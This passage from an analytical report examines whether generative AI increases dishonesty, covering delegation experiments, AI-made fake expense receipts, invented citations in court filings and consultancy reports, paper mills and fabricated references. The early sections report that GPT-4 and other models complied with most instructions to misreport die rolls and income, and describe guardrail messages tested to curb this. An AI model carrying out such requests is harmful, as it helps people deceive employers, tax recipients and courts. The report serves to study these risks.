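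The fourth study used a tax game, in which people who had earned money by sorting numbers had to declare it and pay 35 per cent to the Red Cross. Participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent. Outside readers saw no difference in dishonesty between the instructions written for machines and those written for humans.

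The larger difference was in how often agents complied with the requests. Human agents could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents in the die-roll task for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. They still obeyed only 42 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, while the language model GPT-4 obeyed 93 per cent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. In the tax game, the rates were 26 per cent for people and 61 per cent for GPT-4. A gap remained when people received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for people.

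GPT-4 was sometimes as likely as people to refuse outright. When the writer in the tax game wanted no income declared, human agents and GPT-4 each declared all of it 35 per cent of the time. People complied fully less often because another 39 per cent of them declared part of the income, which GPT-4 did only 4 per cent of the time. Similarly, staff asked for a thoroughly false report may write a mildly flattering one, while an AI tool that does not refuse is likely to write what it was asked for.

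These figures support the earlier argument that AI can replace reluctant accomplices. If a deception needed two agents to cheat fully in the die-roll task, and each decided independently, two people would both comply about 18 per cent of the time and two copies of GPT-4 about 86 per cent. A real manager, though, would choose accomplices more carefully and could offer them more than 50 cents. In a supplementary experiment, participants who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

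### Wordings that reduced cheating

Köbis and colleagues then gave the full-cheating instructions to four models. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. The researchers tried to prevent the cheating with three guardrail messages. The mildest was a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A more specific one described inaccurate reporting of the die roll as dishonest, and the strongest read "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it) or at the end of the user's request.

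GPT-4, the oldest of the four, reported honestly in most cases under every version. The other three still cheated in most cases unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's request. The same ban also worked best in the tax game. In that game, other messages at the end of the user's request also produced mostly honest reports from every model except Llama, but describing the misconduct in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

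The most effective method is awkward to use because someone has to foresee each kind of lie, write a ban for it and attach the ban to requests from people who want to cheat. An employer could do this in its own expenses software, where it knows what a false claim looks like and would bear the loss. A company that wants its staff to produce a false safety report has no reason to add the ban.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. Misreporting a die roll also does not involve making a false document, which a model may be more or less willing to do. The human results should remain valid for longer, including the finding that people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine.

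### Saved effort and moral distance

Köbis and colleagues call the effect a reduction in moral cost, which is different from a reduction in effort. Their design supports this reading. Participants could choose either honest or dishonest example data with one click, and turning the dial towards accuracy was no harder than turning it towards profit. The machines saved some work for honest and dishonest participants alike, so saved effort gave nobody a reason to cheat. The conditions differed in how plainly people had to state the lie.

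Convenience was not much of an attraction either. About half of participants in the second study declined to use the machine, and 74 per cent of those in the third and fourth, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

The default experiments also mainly concern the moral discomfort of cheating, since leaving an answer alone saves a second or two at most. There is therefore little controlled evidence on what opportunity theory emphasises, the effect of reducing the work needed to produce a fake. A good test would require every participant to specify the same lie in full, and vary only whether making the fake document took an hour or a minute. If many more people cheated in the quick version, the cause would be the reduced effort and not vagueness about the lie.

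At work the two effects will usually occur together. An employee who edits a receipt by hand has to choose a false date and total. Telling an AI tool to "make sure the claim goes through" saves the employee from doing the editing and from having to say what should be false. Both e and m in the inequality then fall, and a count of fake receipts could not show which mattered more. Köbis and colleagues add that cheating could rise even if people were no more inclined to request it, because they will delegate more tasks to agents that comply.

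### Bank employees

Few of these experiments involve people acting in a professional role. The best-known exception is *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014). They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online, with up to $20 at stake on each toss. Half the employees beforehand answered questions about their job, and the other half answered questions about ordinary matters, such as how much television they watched.

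Bank employees who had been thinking about their leisure reported winning 51.6 per cent of coin tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reporting. Those who had been thinking about their work reported winning 58.2 per cent, which implies that they misreported about one losing toss in six. The effort, payment and risk were the same for both groups. Cohn and colleagues attributed the difference to the culture of banking, because thinking about work had no such effect on employees from other industries.

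In *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and its Influence on Dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) tried to reproduce the result with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. They observed some cheating, but reminding bankers of their profession did not significantly increase it. The first finding may hold only for one bank or country, or it may have been a fluke. Both studies also relied on banks willing to have their staff tested, which may be more confident in their employees' honesty than most banks are. Together, the studies give little support to the idea that bankers are dishonest as a profession, but they leave open whether particular workplaces weaken their employees' moral reluctance to cheat, as cultural theories of crime hold.

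### From the laboratory to the office

An extra 25 cents is a trivial reason to lie. Abeler and colleagues' finding about stakes suggests that results might look similar at $50, but no die-roll experiment offers stakes close to those of a fraudulent drug trial. Participants also don't risk losing a job. The task is therefore a good way to measure people's moral reluctance to lie, but it poorly predicts how they would act where detection could end a career, because the expected punishment may deter people who would otherwise be willing to lie.

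Most participants also decide alone, whereas an employee can ask a colleague whether everyone pads their claims. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018) let people discuss a die-roll task in small groups and found that they lied more than they had individually. The groups exchanged more arguments for lying than for honesty. Experiments on individuals may therefore understate how readily a department would deceive on its employer's behalf, although a larger group is more likely to include someone who objects.

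Some evidence suggests that people who cheat in these tasks also cheat elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues cite studies that link die-roll cheating to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, though only the last concerns work. Such a link helps predict which people will cheat, but is much less useful for predicting how many will. Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, and the Germans on the telephone barely lied. An employer could not expect the cheating rate from either setting to match the rate among its expense claims.

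## Fake receipts and admitted cheating: detection data and surveys

Expense claims provide the clearest evidence so far that ordinary employees use AI to fabricate documents. The most quoted figures come from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software. In March 2025, AI-made receipts were 0 per cent of the fakes its software flagged. The share was about 14 per cent in September 2025, according to *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the British accountants' body ICAEW. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8 per cent. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), AppZen caught 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, who used them to claim $148,143.

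The PYMNTS title is wrong, because the 71 per cent is a share of flagged fake receipts, not of all expense fraud. An employee who charges a family dinner to the company, for example, commits expense fraud with a genuine receipt. Thrift (2026), in *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud*, cites an unnamed study that linked AI-generated documents to about $175 million, or 5 per cent, of an estimated $3.5 billion in expense and travel fraud.

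### A share is not a rate

AI's share of the fakes could have reached 70.8 per cent even if the total number of fakes had not increased. Suppose AppZen used to catch 100 fakes a month, all made from templates. The table shows three possible outcomes, using AppZen's average values of $182 for a template fake and $101 for an AI-made one.

| Change in the total | Template fakes | AI fakes | All fakes | Value claimed |
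|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 100 | $18,200 |
| Template fakes hold steady | 100 | 242 | 342 | $42,700 |
| Total rises by 30% | 38 | 92 | 130 | $16,200 |
| Total holds steady | 29 | 71 | 100 | $12,500 |

If employees kept making as many template fakes as before, the total rose about 3.4 times. If the total held steady, AI only replaced templates, much as ink-jet printers seem to have replaced presses among American counterfeiters, and the fakes were worth almost a third less. The figure of 1,471 doesn't help to show which happened, because Thrift reports that it covers twelve months, while the 70.8 per cent describes the end of that period. Dividing 1,471 by 70.8 per cent therefore doesn't give the total number of fakes.

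The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the number of fraudulent receipts AppZen caught had risen by about 30 per cent since May 2024, and that chatbots had produced about 30 per cent of them. For every 100 fakes AppZen caught in May 2024, it was therefore catching about 130 by late summer 2025, of which 39 came from chatbots and 91 from older methods. On that arithmetic, chatbot fakes replaced nine of the older kind and added 30 to the total.

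The 30 per cent share conflicts with the 14 per cent that AppZen gave for the same September. The lower figure refers to fraudulent documents, which may include invoices as well as receipts. If 14 per cent is right, about 18 of the 130 fakes came from AI and 112 from older methods, so fakes made by older methods were increasing too.

By either figure, AppZen caught more fakes, but employees may not have submitted more. AppZen started building a detector for chatbot-made receipts only after ChatGPT began to produce realistic images. The new detector may account for some of the extra fakes, and its absence may partly explain the zero for March 2025. AppZen may also have checked more receipts in the later period. If it checked 30 per cent more, it would have caught 30 per cent more fakes even if the rate of cheating had not changed.

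The relevant rate is the share of submitted receipts that are fake. AppZen's technology chief, Kunal Verma, gives no figure for it, but says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes "still represent an extremely small percentage of all receipts".

The New York Times article also gives rough numbers for two of AppZen's competitors. Expensify detects hundreds of AI-made receipts a month among the millions it processes, which is less than one in 2,000 if it handles at least two million a month. SAP Concur's auditing tool flagged about 1 per cent of the receipts it checked as potentially AI-generated, at least 20 times Expensify's rate.

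False alarms could account for most of that difference. Suppose one receipt in 2,000 is AI-made, and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine receipts. Among 100,000 receipts, it would flag about 1,000 genuine ones and at most 50 fakes. A tool can therefore flag 1 per cent of receipts even when fakes are very rare. Neither company gave an earlier rate for comparison, so their numbers can't show whether fabrication has increased.

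### Smaller claims and repeat offenders

AppZen's figures fit the prediction that easier fabrication makes the average fake smaller. The median AI-made receipt was for $32. The mean was much higher, partly because of a few large claims. One telecoms employee in Australia used 11 receipts to claim $12,900, which was almost 9 per cent of the total value.

The drop in size is also some evidence against pure replacement. If the people who used templates had only changed tools, they would presumably have kept claiming about $182 at a time. But Verma thinks cheats have moved from one large fake to "a pile of tiny ones" that fall below the limit for automatic approval. If so, the number of fakes could rise while the same people took the same amount of money. Auditors may also have ignored small template fakes, which would make the old average too high.

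How many fakes each person submitted bears on whether AI draws in new offenders or gives existing ones a faster method. The 745 employees averaged about two fakes each, worth $199 in total. Thrift describes one Fortune 10 company where 142 employees in 22 countries submitted 340 fakes, almost a quarter of all those AppZen found. Treasury News Network reports a repeat offender rate of 41 per cent at a Fortune 10 company, probably the same one. If that means 41 per cent of the 142 were caught more than once, about 58 people submitted three-quarters of that company's fakes, and the other 84 submitted one each. At a European chain of opticians, one employee submitted 45.

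Both groups in the theory therefore seem to be present: a minority who fabricate habitually and a larger number who were caught once. It is still unclear how many of them are new to cheating. AppZen could find out by checking whether the 745 had submitted template fakes before 2025. Employees who had never done so would be the most likely marginal offenders.

AppZen's chief executive, Anant Kale, told The New York Times that an employee's first fake receipt is often for a legitimate expense. The employee loses a receipt, makes a replacement, finds that nobody notices, and does it again. This progression could matter more than the reduced effort of making a fake. Few people are very reluctant to recreate the receipt for a lunch they really bought, and in doing so they learn how to fake a receipt and how little the finance department checks. However, Kale's account is an impression, and he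 did not say how many employees go on to invent expenses.

AI may also have saved forgers less effort than the headlines imply. Before chatbots could make receipts, people generally used template websites (Gaetano 2026, *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*). AppZen claims on a sales page, *AI-generated fake receipts*, that people created more than 3.5 million receipts on the four most popular of these sites in six months. Nobody knows how many of those receipts ended up in an expense claim. But if forging a receipt on a website already took only a few minutes, a chatbot mainly helps people who didn't know about these sites or wouldn't have looked for one.

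### Four in ten employees

Surveys suggest far more fabrication than detectors do. In May 2026, Emburse, which also sells expense software, commissioned an online survey of 1,000 professionally employed adults in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom. According to Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026), 40 per cent of the Americans had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. Nineteen per cent had invented a purchase, 15 per cent had inflated a real one, and 6 per cent had replaced a lost receipt to claim money they were owed.

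Emburse's company article on the same survey, *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026), gives 29 per cent for the United Kingdom and 34 per cent overall. Of those who admitted to it, 36 per cent had used AI tools that their employer paid for.

Emburse describes the answers inconsistently. Its press release says that 19 per cent of Americans invented a purchase, but its article says that 19 per cent used a fake receipt to get back more than they had spent, which sounds like inflating a real purchase. Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate* says the British 29 per cent used AI to "generate or manipulate" receipts to top up their salary. That covers altering a real receipt, and seems to leave out anyone who replaced a lost one. Without the exact questions, it is hard to know what people were admitting to.

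Another reason to doubt the sample is that nine per cent of respondents said they had built their own AI tools to generate fake receipts, which would be roughly a quarter of those who said they had made a fake receipt. Some may have counted a saved prompt as a tool, and others may have clicked "yes" without reading. The stated margin of error, 3 percentage points, covers only random sampling error, not careless answers or differences between people who take online surveys and other employees. Emburse also gains if finance departments are alarmed, and its press release calls AI-powered prevention and detection "the only effective defense". However, people usually under-report their own misconduct, so the true figure could in principle be higher.

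AppZen's data make a higher figure unlikely. Suppose the 174 companies where it found AI-made receipts had only 1,000 employees each who claimed expenses, a low guess for a group that includes a Fortune 10 company. If 34 per cent of those employees had used a fake, there would be about 59,000 offenders. AppZen caught 745, just over 1 per cent of that number. Little of the gap comes from the survey asking about any time in the past while AppZen counted only twelve months, because image generators could not make convincing receipts until about a year before the survey.

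AppZen could well be missing many fake receipts. Its software first looks for unusual spending and then examines those receipts for signs that a chatbot made them, so a $32 lunch on an ordinary working day might never reach the second check. But the software would have to be close to useless to miss almost 99 per cent of offenders, so it seems more likely that the survey also overstates the number. Channel Post MEA's *AI‑Generated Receipts Expose New Vulnerabilities in Corporate Travel Spend* describes another survey, of finance chiefs, travel managers and business travellers, in which one in ten said they knew such fraud was already happening in their organisation. This is weak evidence because people hide fraud from their colleagues, but it suggests a number below 40 per cent.

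### Asking the same question twice

A single survey cannot show a trend, and Emburse has earlier data on only one relevant kind of cheating. In 2026, 27 per cent of Americans said they had passed off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances, 3 points more than in a 2024 survey. Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Passing off a personal purchase usually requires no fabrication, since the employee has a genuine receipt. Easier forgery should therefore not make it much more common, and the small change fits that prediction. This would be strong evidence for the theory if fabricated receipts had meanwhile risen sharply among the same kind of people, but Emburse did not publish a 2024 figure for fabricated receipts. Other things also changed between the surveys. The share who had considered passing off a personal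 purchase rose by 11 points, which suggests that employees were under more financial pressure. A different polling firm also ran the earlier survey, which included only full-time workers under 65.

The data on schools allow a better comparison. Lee, Pope and colleagues (2024) surveyed American high-school students before and after the release of ChatGPT and found that the overall level of cheating held steady. Unlike AppZen's percentages, this result measures a total, because the survey asked about every kind of cheating.

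This result counts against a simple version of opportunity theory, in which any easier method produces more cheating. A more careful version can accommodate it, because students could already copy a friend's homework in a few minutes and ChatGPT may not have saved them much effort. The later answers also date from soon after ChatGPT appeared, and Canadian forgers took years to adopt the ink-jet printer. Newer surveys can test whether the result has lasted only if they also ask about all kinds of cheating. A rise in the number of students who use AI for schoolwork would not be enough to show that cheating had increased, since many of them use it to explain a problem or check an answer.

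### Fraud examiners' figures

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes the best-known figures on fraud by employees, based on cases its members investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) covers 1,921 cases with a median loss of $145,000, and *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases with a median loss of $104,000. In both reports, examiners estimated that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud.

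The number of cases depends on how many members submit one, so the extra 481 do not mean that fraud became more common. AI can explain little of the fall in the median loss, although it looks like the predicted shift towards small deceptions. Examiners closed the cases in the 2026 report between January 2024 and September 2025, according to PBMares, an accounting firm. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected, so most of these frauds began before employees could make receipts with a chatbot.

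The ACFE asks each member for the largest case they have recently investigated, so its method would probably miss a wave of small fakes. In an earlier edition, about 13 per cent of cases involved inflated or invented expenses, with a median loss of $50,000. An employee would need more than 1,500 receipts, each worth as much as the median AI-made one, to reach $50,000.

In SAS's *Study*, published by a company that sells fraud-detection software, 75 per cent of the fraud specialists surveyed reported a slight to significant increase in document forgery with generative AI. Some increase was almost certain, because nobody could forge documents this way until recently, so this result does not show whether forgery as a whole has grown.

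### Inspecting receipts and checking purchases

Some accountants think ordinary review is enough. Ian Pay, who heads data analytics and technology at ICAEW, said in November 2025 that he had yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool him. He looks for missing tax and store numbers, and for creases that are too uniform. In his view, only organisations that approve claims without checking them are in real trouble, and they should already have had a proper review process. Chris Juneau of SAP Concur, by contrast, tells customers, "Do not trust your eyes."

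Pay can't know about the fakes that fooled him, so his record is weak evidence that inspection works, and image generators have improved since he spoke. His point about proper review is stronger, because a good reviewer does more than look at the receipt. ICAEW also quotes Esther Phillips, a lawyer who advises comparing receipts with employees' diaries and past claims. That check works equally well against a perfect forgery if reviewers have time to do it. They usually don't for claims of $32, so many companies approve such claims automatically.

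To save money, an employer might check only a random 10 per cent of the claims below the approval limit. If the only penalty were repayment, this would deter only cautious employees, but most employers can also dismiss someone for fraud. Matching every receipt to a card payment costs less per claim and exposes an invented purchase however convincing the receipt looks. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* describes how Sofidel, a tissue-paper manufacturer with 7,000 employees, replaced staff reimbursements with prepaid cards. Sofidel's employees can no longer profit from an invented lunch, but they could still use the card for lunch with a friend and report it as a business expense.

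## False material in court filings, consultancy reports and research papers

Most invented citations in court filings are careless falsehoods, as are many of the false references in consultancy reports and research papers. Fake receipts and the papers that businesses fabricate and sell are deliberate.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the fullest count in his online database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which he started in April 2025. He generally includes a court decision only if the judge found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. The database therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed or that judges did not mention.

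*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools.

Some of the fall may be due to delays in finding decisions. Around the end of 2025, Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of 712 cases. Charlotin's latest figures imply that 944 of his cases date from before 2026, so he must have added more than 200 of them later. If he finds 23 per cent more cases from the third quarter, that quarter will match the first. The fourth-quarter figure looks low enough to indicate a real decline, but it is the least complete.

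Charlotin's explanation for the decline is plausible but unproven. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same 100 or so legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, with an error rate of 6.57 per cent. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, so its successors may be better. Liu and colleagues also note that invented citations were exceedingly rare before generative AI, so there was no older method for AI to replace, as there was with banknotes and receipts.

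Most of the people in the database have no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, identified the firms in 114 of the cases involving lawyers from June 2023 to October 2025. Half the firms were solo practices, and another 40 per cent had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so this does not show that their lawyers are much more careless than others. They do, however, have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

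Courts may also be seeing more false citations because more people are representing themselves. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that the share of federal civil plaintiffs who do so rose from 11.33 per cent before generative AI to 16.94 per cent after it. The complaints that its measure flagged as AI-written contained more citations than others and came disproportionately from first-time litigants. If more people without legal training cite more cases, false citations will increase even if the error rate per citation stays the same.

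### Why most cases are failures to check

Citing an invented case is a poor way to mislead a judge, because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look it up, can do so in a minute, and knows who signed the brief. Misdescribing a real case would work better, since it takes longer to expose. In the earlier inequality, an invented case carries a high chance of detection and a small gain, so few people would choose this deception if they thought about it.

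Most of the court cases seem to involve ignorance or poor judgment rather than a plan to deceive. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the cases as mostly sad stories of one bad decision leading to another, with a few of "unremorseful willfulness". But a lawyer facing punishment has good reason to claim ignorance, and a judge can seldom disprove the claim. As UNC Law Library also points out, the records cover only people who were caught, and a deliberate misdescription of a real case is less likely to be caught than an invented case.

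Opportunity may also influence carelessness, though the theory is about choices to offend. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research in which service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to errors. Checking takes time, and people have less reason to do it when they expect no one to notice a mistake. A capable guardian can therefore reduce careless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones.

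Not knowing that AI could invent cases was a reasonable excuse in early 2023, before a New York judge fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. By February 2026, a federal appeals court no longer accepted it. In the court's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) wrote that pleading ignorance of the risk is "certainly no longer" an excuse, if it ever was one.

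At the error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, 6.57 per cent of a model's citations are wrong. If the errors are independent, a brief with 20 unchecked citations has a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong citation. A lawyer who knows this does not know that any particular citation is false, so filing the brief falls short of deception about the law. However, a lawyer's signature in an American federal court also certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who signs without checking anything comes close to lying about having checked.

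The excuse is even weaker when the same lawyers do it again. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. Masnick (2026) reports that after lawyers for an American campaign group were caught citing fake cases, they filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

### How judges respond

The clearest dishonesty often begins after someone notices the fake.

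| Case | What the lawyer did once there was a problem | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Stood by the fake cases and filed copies of them, also made by ChatGPT | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Said nothing to the court, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension, with 90 days served |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | Gave evasive answers about using AI | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
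| *LeTennier* | Went on citing fake cases after a warning | $5,000 |

The first four rows draw on Charlotin, Elrod and Vaquill, and the last on the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. In *Mata*, the judge found bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance" as well as false statements. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors, and accepted that the lawyer had probably not known about them when she filed. It said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty had she been more forthcoming in her later answers.

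Some corrections are also misleading. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which lawyers corrected a brief by removing the quotation marks around invented quotations, but left the false descriptions of the cases. According to Vaquill, an Oregon court called a similar correction a coverup. By the time lawyers make such a correction, they know the brief is unreliable, so a claim of innocent error is much less convincing than it was for the original.

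Penalties vary widely. Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with an order to pay money. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of errors.

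Courts have also given opposing lawyers a stronger reason to look for fakes. Bloomberg Government's version of the *AI-Faked Cases* article reports that the largest payments now result from opponents claiming back the time they spent contesting a filing that contained fakes. In opportunity theory, the court acts as a super controller and the opponent as a paid guardian. This incentive could help explain a real fall in cases in 2026, but it could also have increased the count by leading opponents to find more fakes.

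### Invented references in reports for governments

Unlike a court filing, a consultancy report has no opposing lawyer to check it. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, had written the review under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book credited to one of his colleagues. The review also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

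The government published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the review said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

There is no public evidence that anyone at Deloitte knew the references were false, so this case is closer to those of the careless lawyers than to that of a ministry publishing figures it knows to be wrong. It is still hard to excuse, because *Mata* was two years old by then and Deloitte advises other organisations on how to use AI. The department may be right that the recommendations didn't depend on the false references, but that raises the question of what the references were for. Readers take a long list of sources as a sign that someone has done the reading. Generative AI makes it easy to produce the list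 without the reading, much as it made tailored job applications a poor guide to a worker's ability.

In May 2025, a White House commission's report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, and officials blamed formatting. Later that year, journalists found invented references in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. These cases show that false references can get past both the author and the client. No database like Charlotin's exists for consultancy reports, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

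### Paper mills

Research also has paper mills, businesses that deliberately produce false or very poor papers and sell authorship to people who need publications. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected lists of papers that investigators suspected of coming from mills. These papers were doubling in number every 1.5 years, while all scientific papers doubled about every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would multiply tenfold in five years, while the total literature would grow by 26 per cent.

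Most of the measured growth happened before ChatGPT, so generative AI did not start it. Paper mills had already made fabrication easy for researchers, who needed money to buy a fake paper but no skill with data or images. The early growth therefore fits opportunity theory, but the opportunity came from paper mills rather than AI.

It is harder to tell whether AI has since accelerated the growth. Investigators often recognise mill papers by reused images or odd phrases left by software that disguises copied text. A mill that generates new images and fluent text leaves fewer of these signs, so the count of detected papers could level off while the true number rises. The count could also rise because more volunteers are looking.

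Paper mills also benefit when editors fail to stop them. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* who had handled 1.3 per cent of its papers but 30.2 per cent of those it later retracted. Some of these editors may have been careless, but the pattern suggests that others were helping the authors. If so, those authors did not need more convincing fakes.

### Formulaic health papers

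The US government runs a large health survey called NHANES and makes its data freely available. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that used the survey to link one factor, such as a vitamin level, to one condition, such as depression.

| Period | Formulaic NHANES papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | About 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
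| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The first jump came in 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November of that year, so something else had already started the rise. AI may have helped with the later increases, since it can write both the analysis code and the text. From 2021 onwards, 292 of 316 papers had a first author based in China, compared with 2 of 25 before then. A tool that spread around the world would not by itself produce such a concentration. Paper mills, ready-made software for extracting the data, and pressure on Chinese doctors to publish are all more likely to have started the rise.

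These papers need not contain any fabrication, because the survey data are real, but a researcher who tests enough pairs of variables will find links by chance. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers on depression and found that only 13 of the links survived a standard correction for multiple tests. An author who ran hundreds of tests and reported one as the only one would be deceiving readers, but an author who ran a single test that others had also run might be honest.

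### Invented references in research papers

Invented references are the only kind of false research material that clearly began to increase after generative AI arrived. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. Some real references fail to match, for example because of a misprint, so the researchers measured the failure rate before ChatGPT and counted only the excess as invented. The share of references that failed to match was stable until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024.

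By August 2025, an estimated 0.21 per cent of references in biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) were invented, as were 1.91 per cent of those on SSRN, a site for papers in social science and law. Zhao and colleagues projected about 147,000 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *Fabricated citations* (2026). The share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The audit begins in January 2023, so it cannot show how common invented references were before ChatGPT.

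Studies of single fields show the same trend. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references at a leading computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

The two large studies report rates as well as totals, so greater output cannot explain the rise they found. Faulty detection is a more serious worry. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, retracts his earlier finding that 17 per cent of references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. His software had misread the PDF files, and none of the references it flagged were fabricated. When he checked the original source files, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 per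 cent.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Such errors affect Zhao and colleagues' results less because they subtract the failure rate from before ChatGPT. Their results would still be misleading if authors had begun citing more real sources that the databases don't cover, but that could hardly explain such a steep rise.

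The distribution of false references within papers suggests carelessness. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from papers in which a few references were false and the rest were real, as one would expect if authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. İlter found 11 of his 13 fakes in two papers, but even the worse of these had only 7 among 336 references. Authors would also gain little by deliberately inventing references when real ones are easy to find. However, Topaz and colleagues list paper mills and intentional misconduct as possible causes alongside uncritical use of AI, and neither large study can establish the cause of any single fake.

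The authors involved had published much less than their peers before 2023, and have since caught up. Their output on SSRN grew about three times as much as that of comparable authors. AI may have let inexperienced people write more papers than they can check. Reviewers catch few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues compared biology preprints with the versions later published in journals and found that 85 per cent of the invented references remained.

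### What researchers admit

None of these counts measures how many researchers knowingly invent data. The best baseline for that is a 2020 survey of Dutch academics, which Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) report in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. They used a technique in which chance partly determines each answer, so no individual "yes" is incriminating. From 6,813 responses, they estimated that 4.3 per cent of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2 per cent had falsified it, for instance by altering results.

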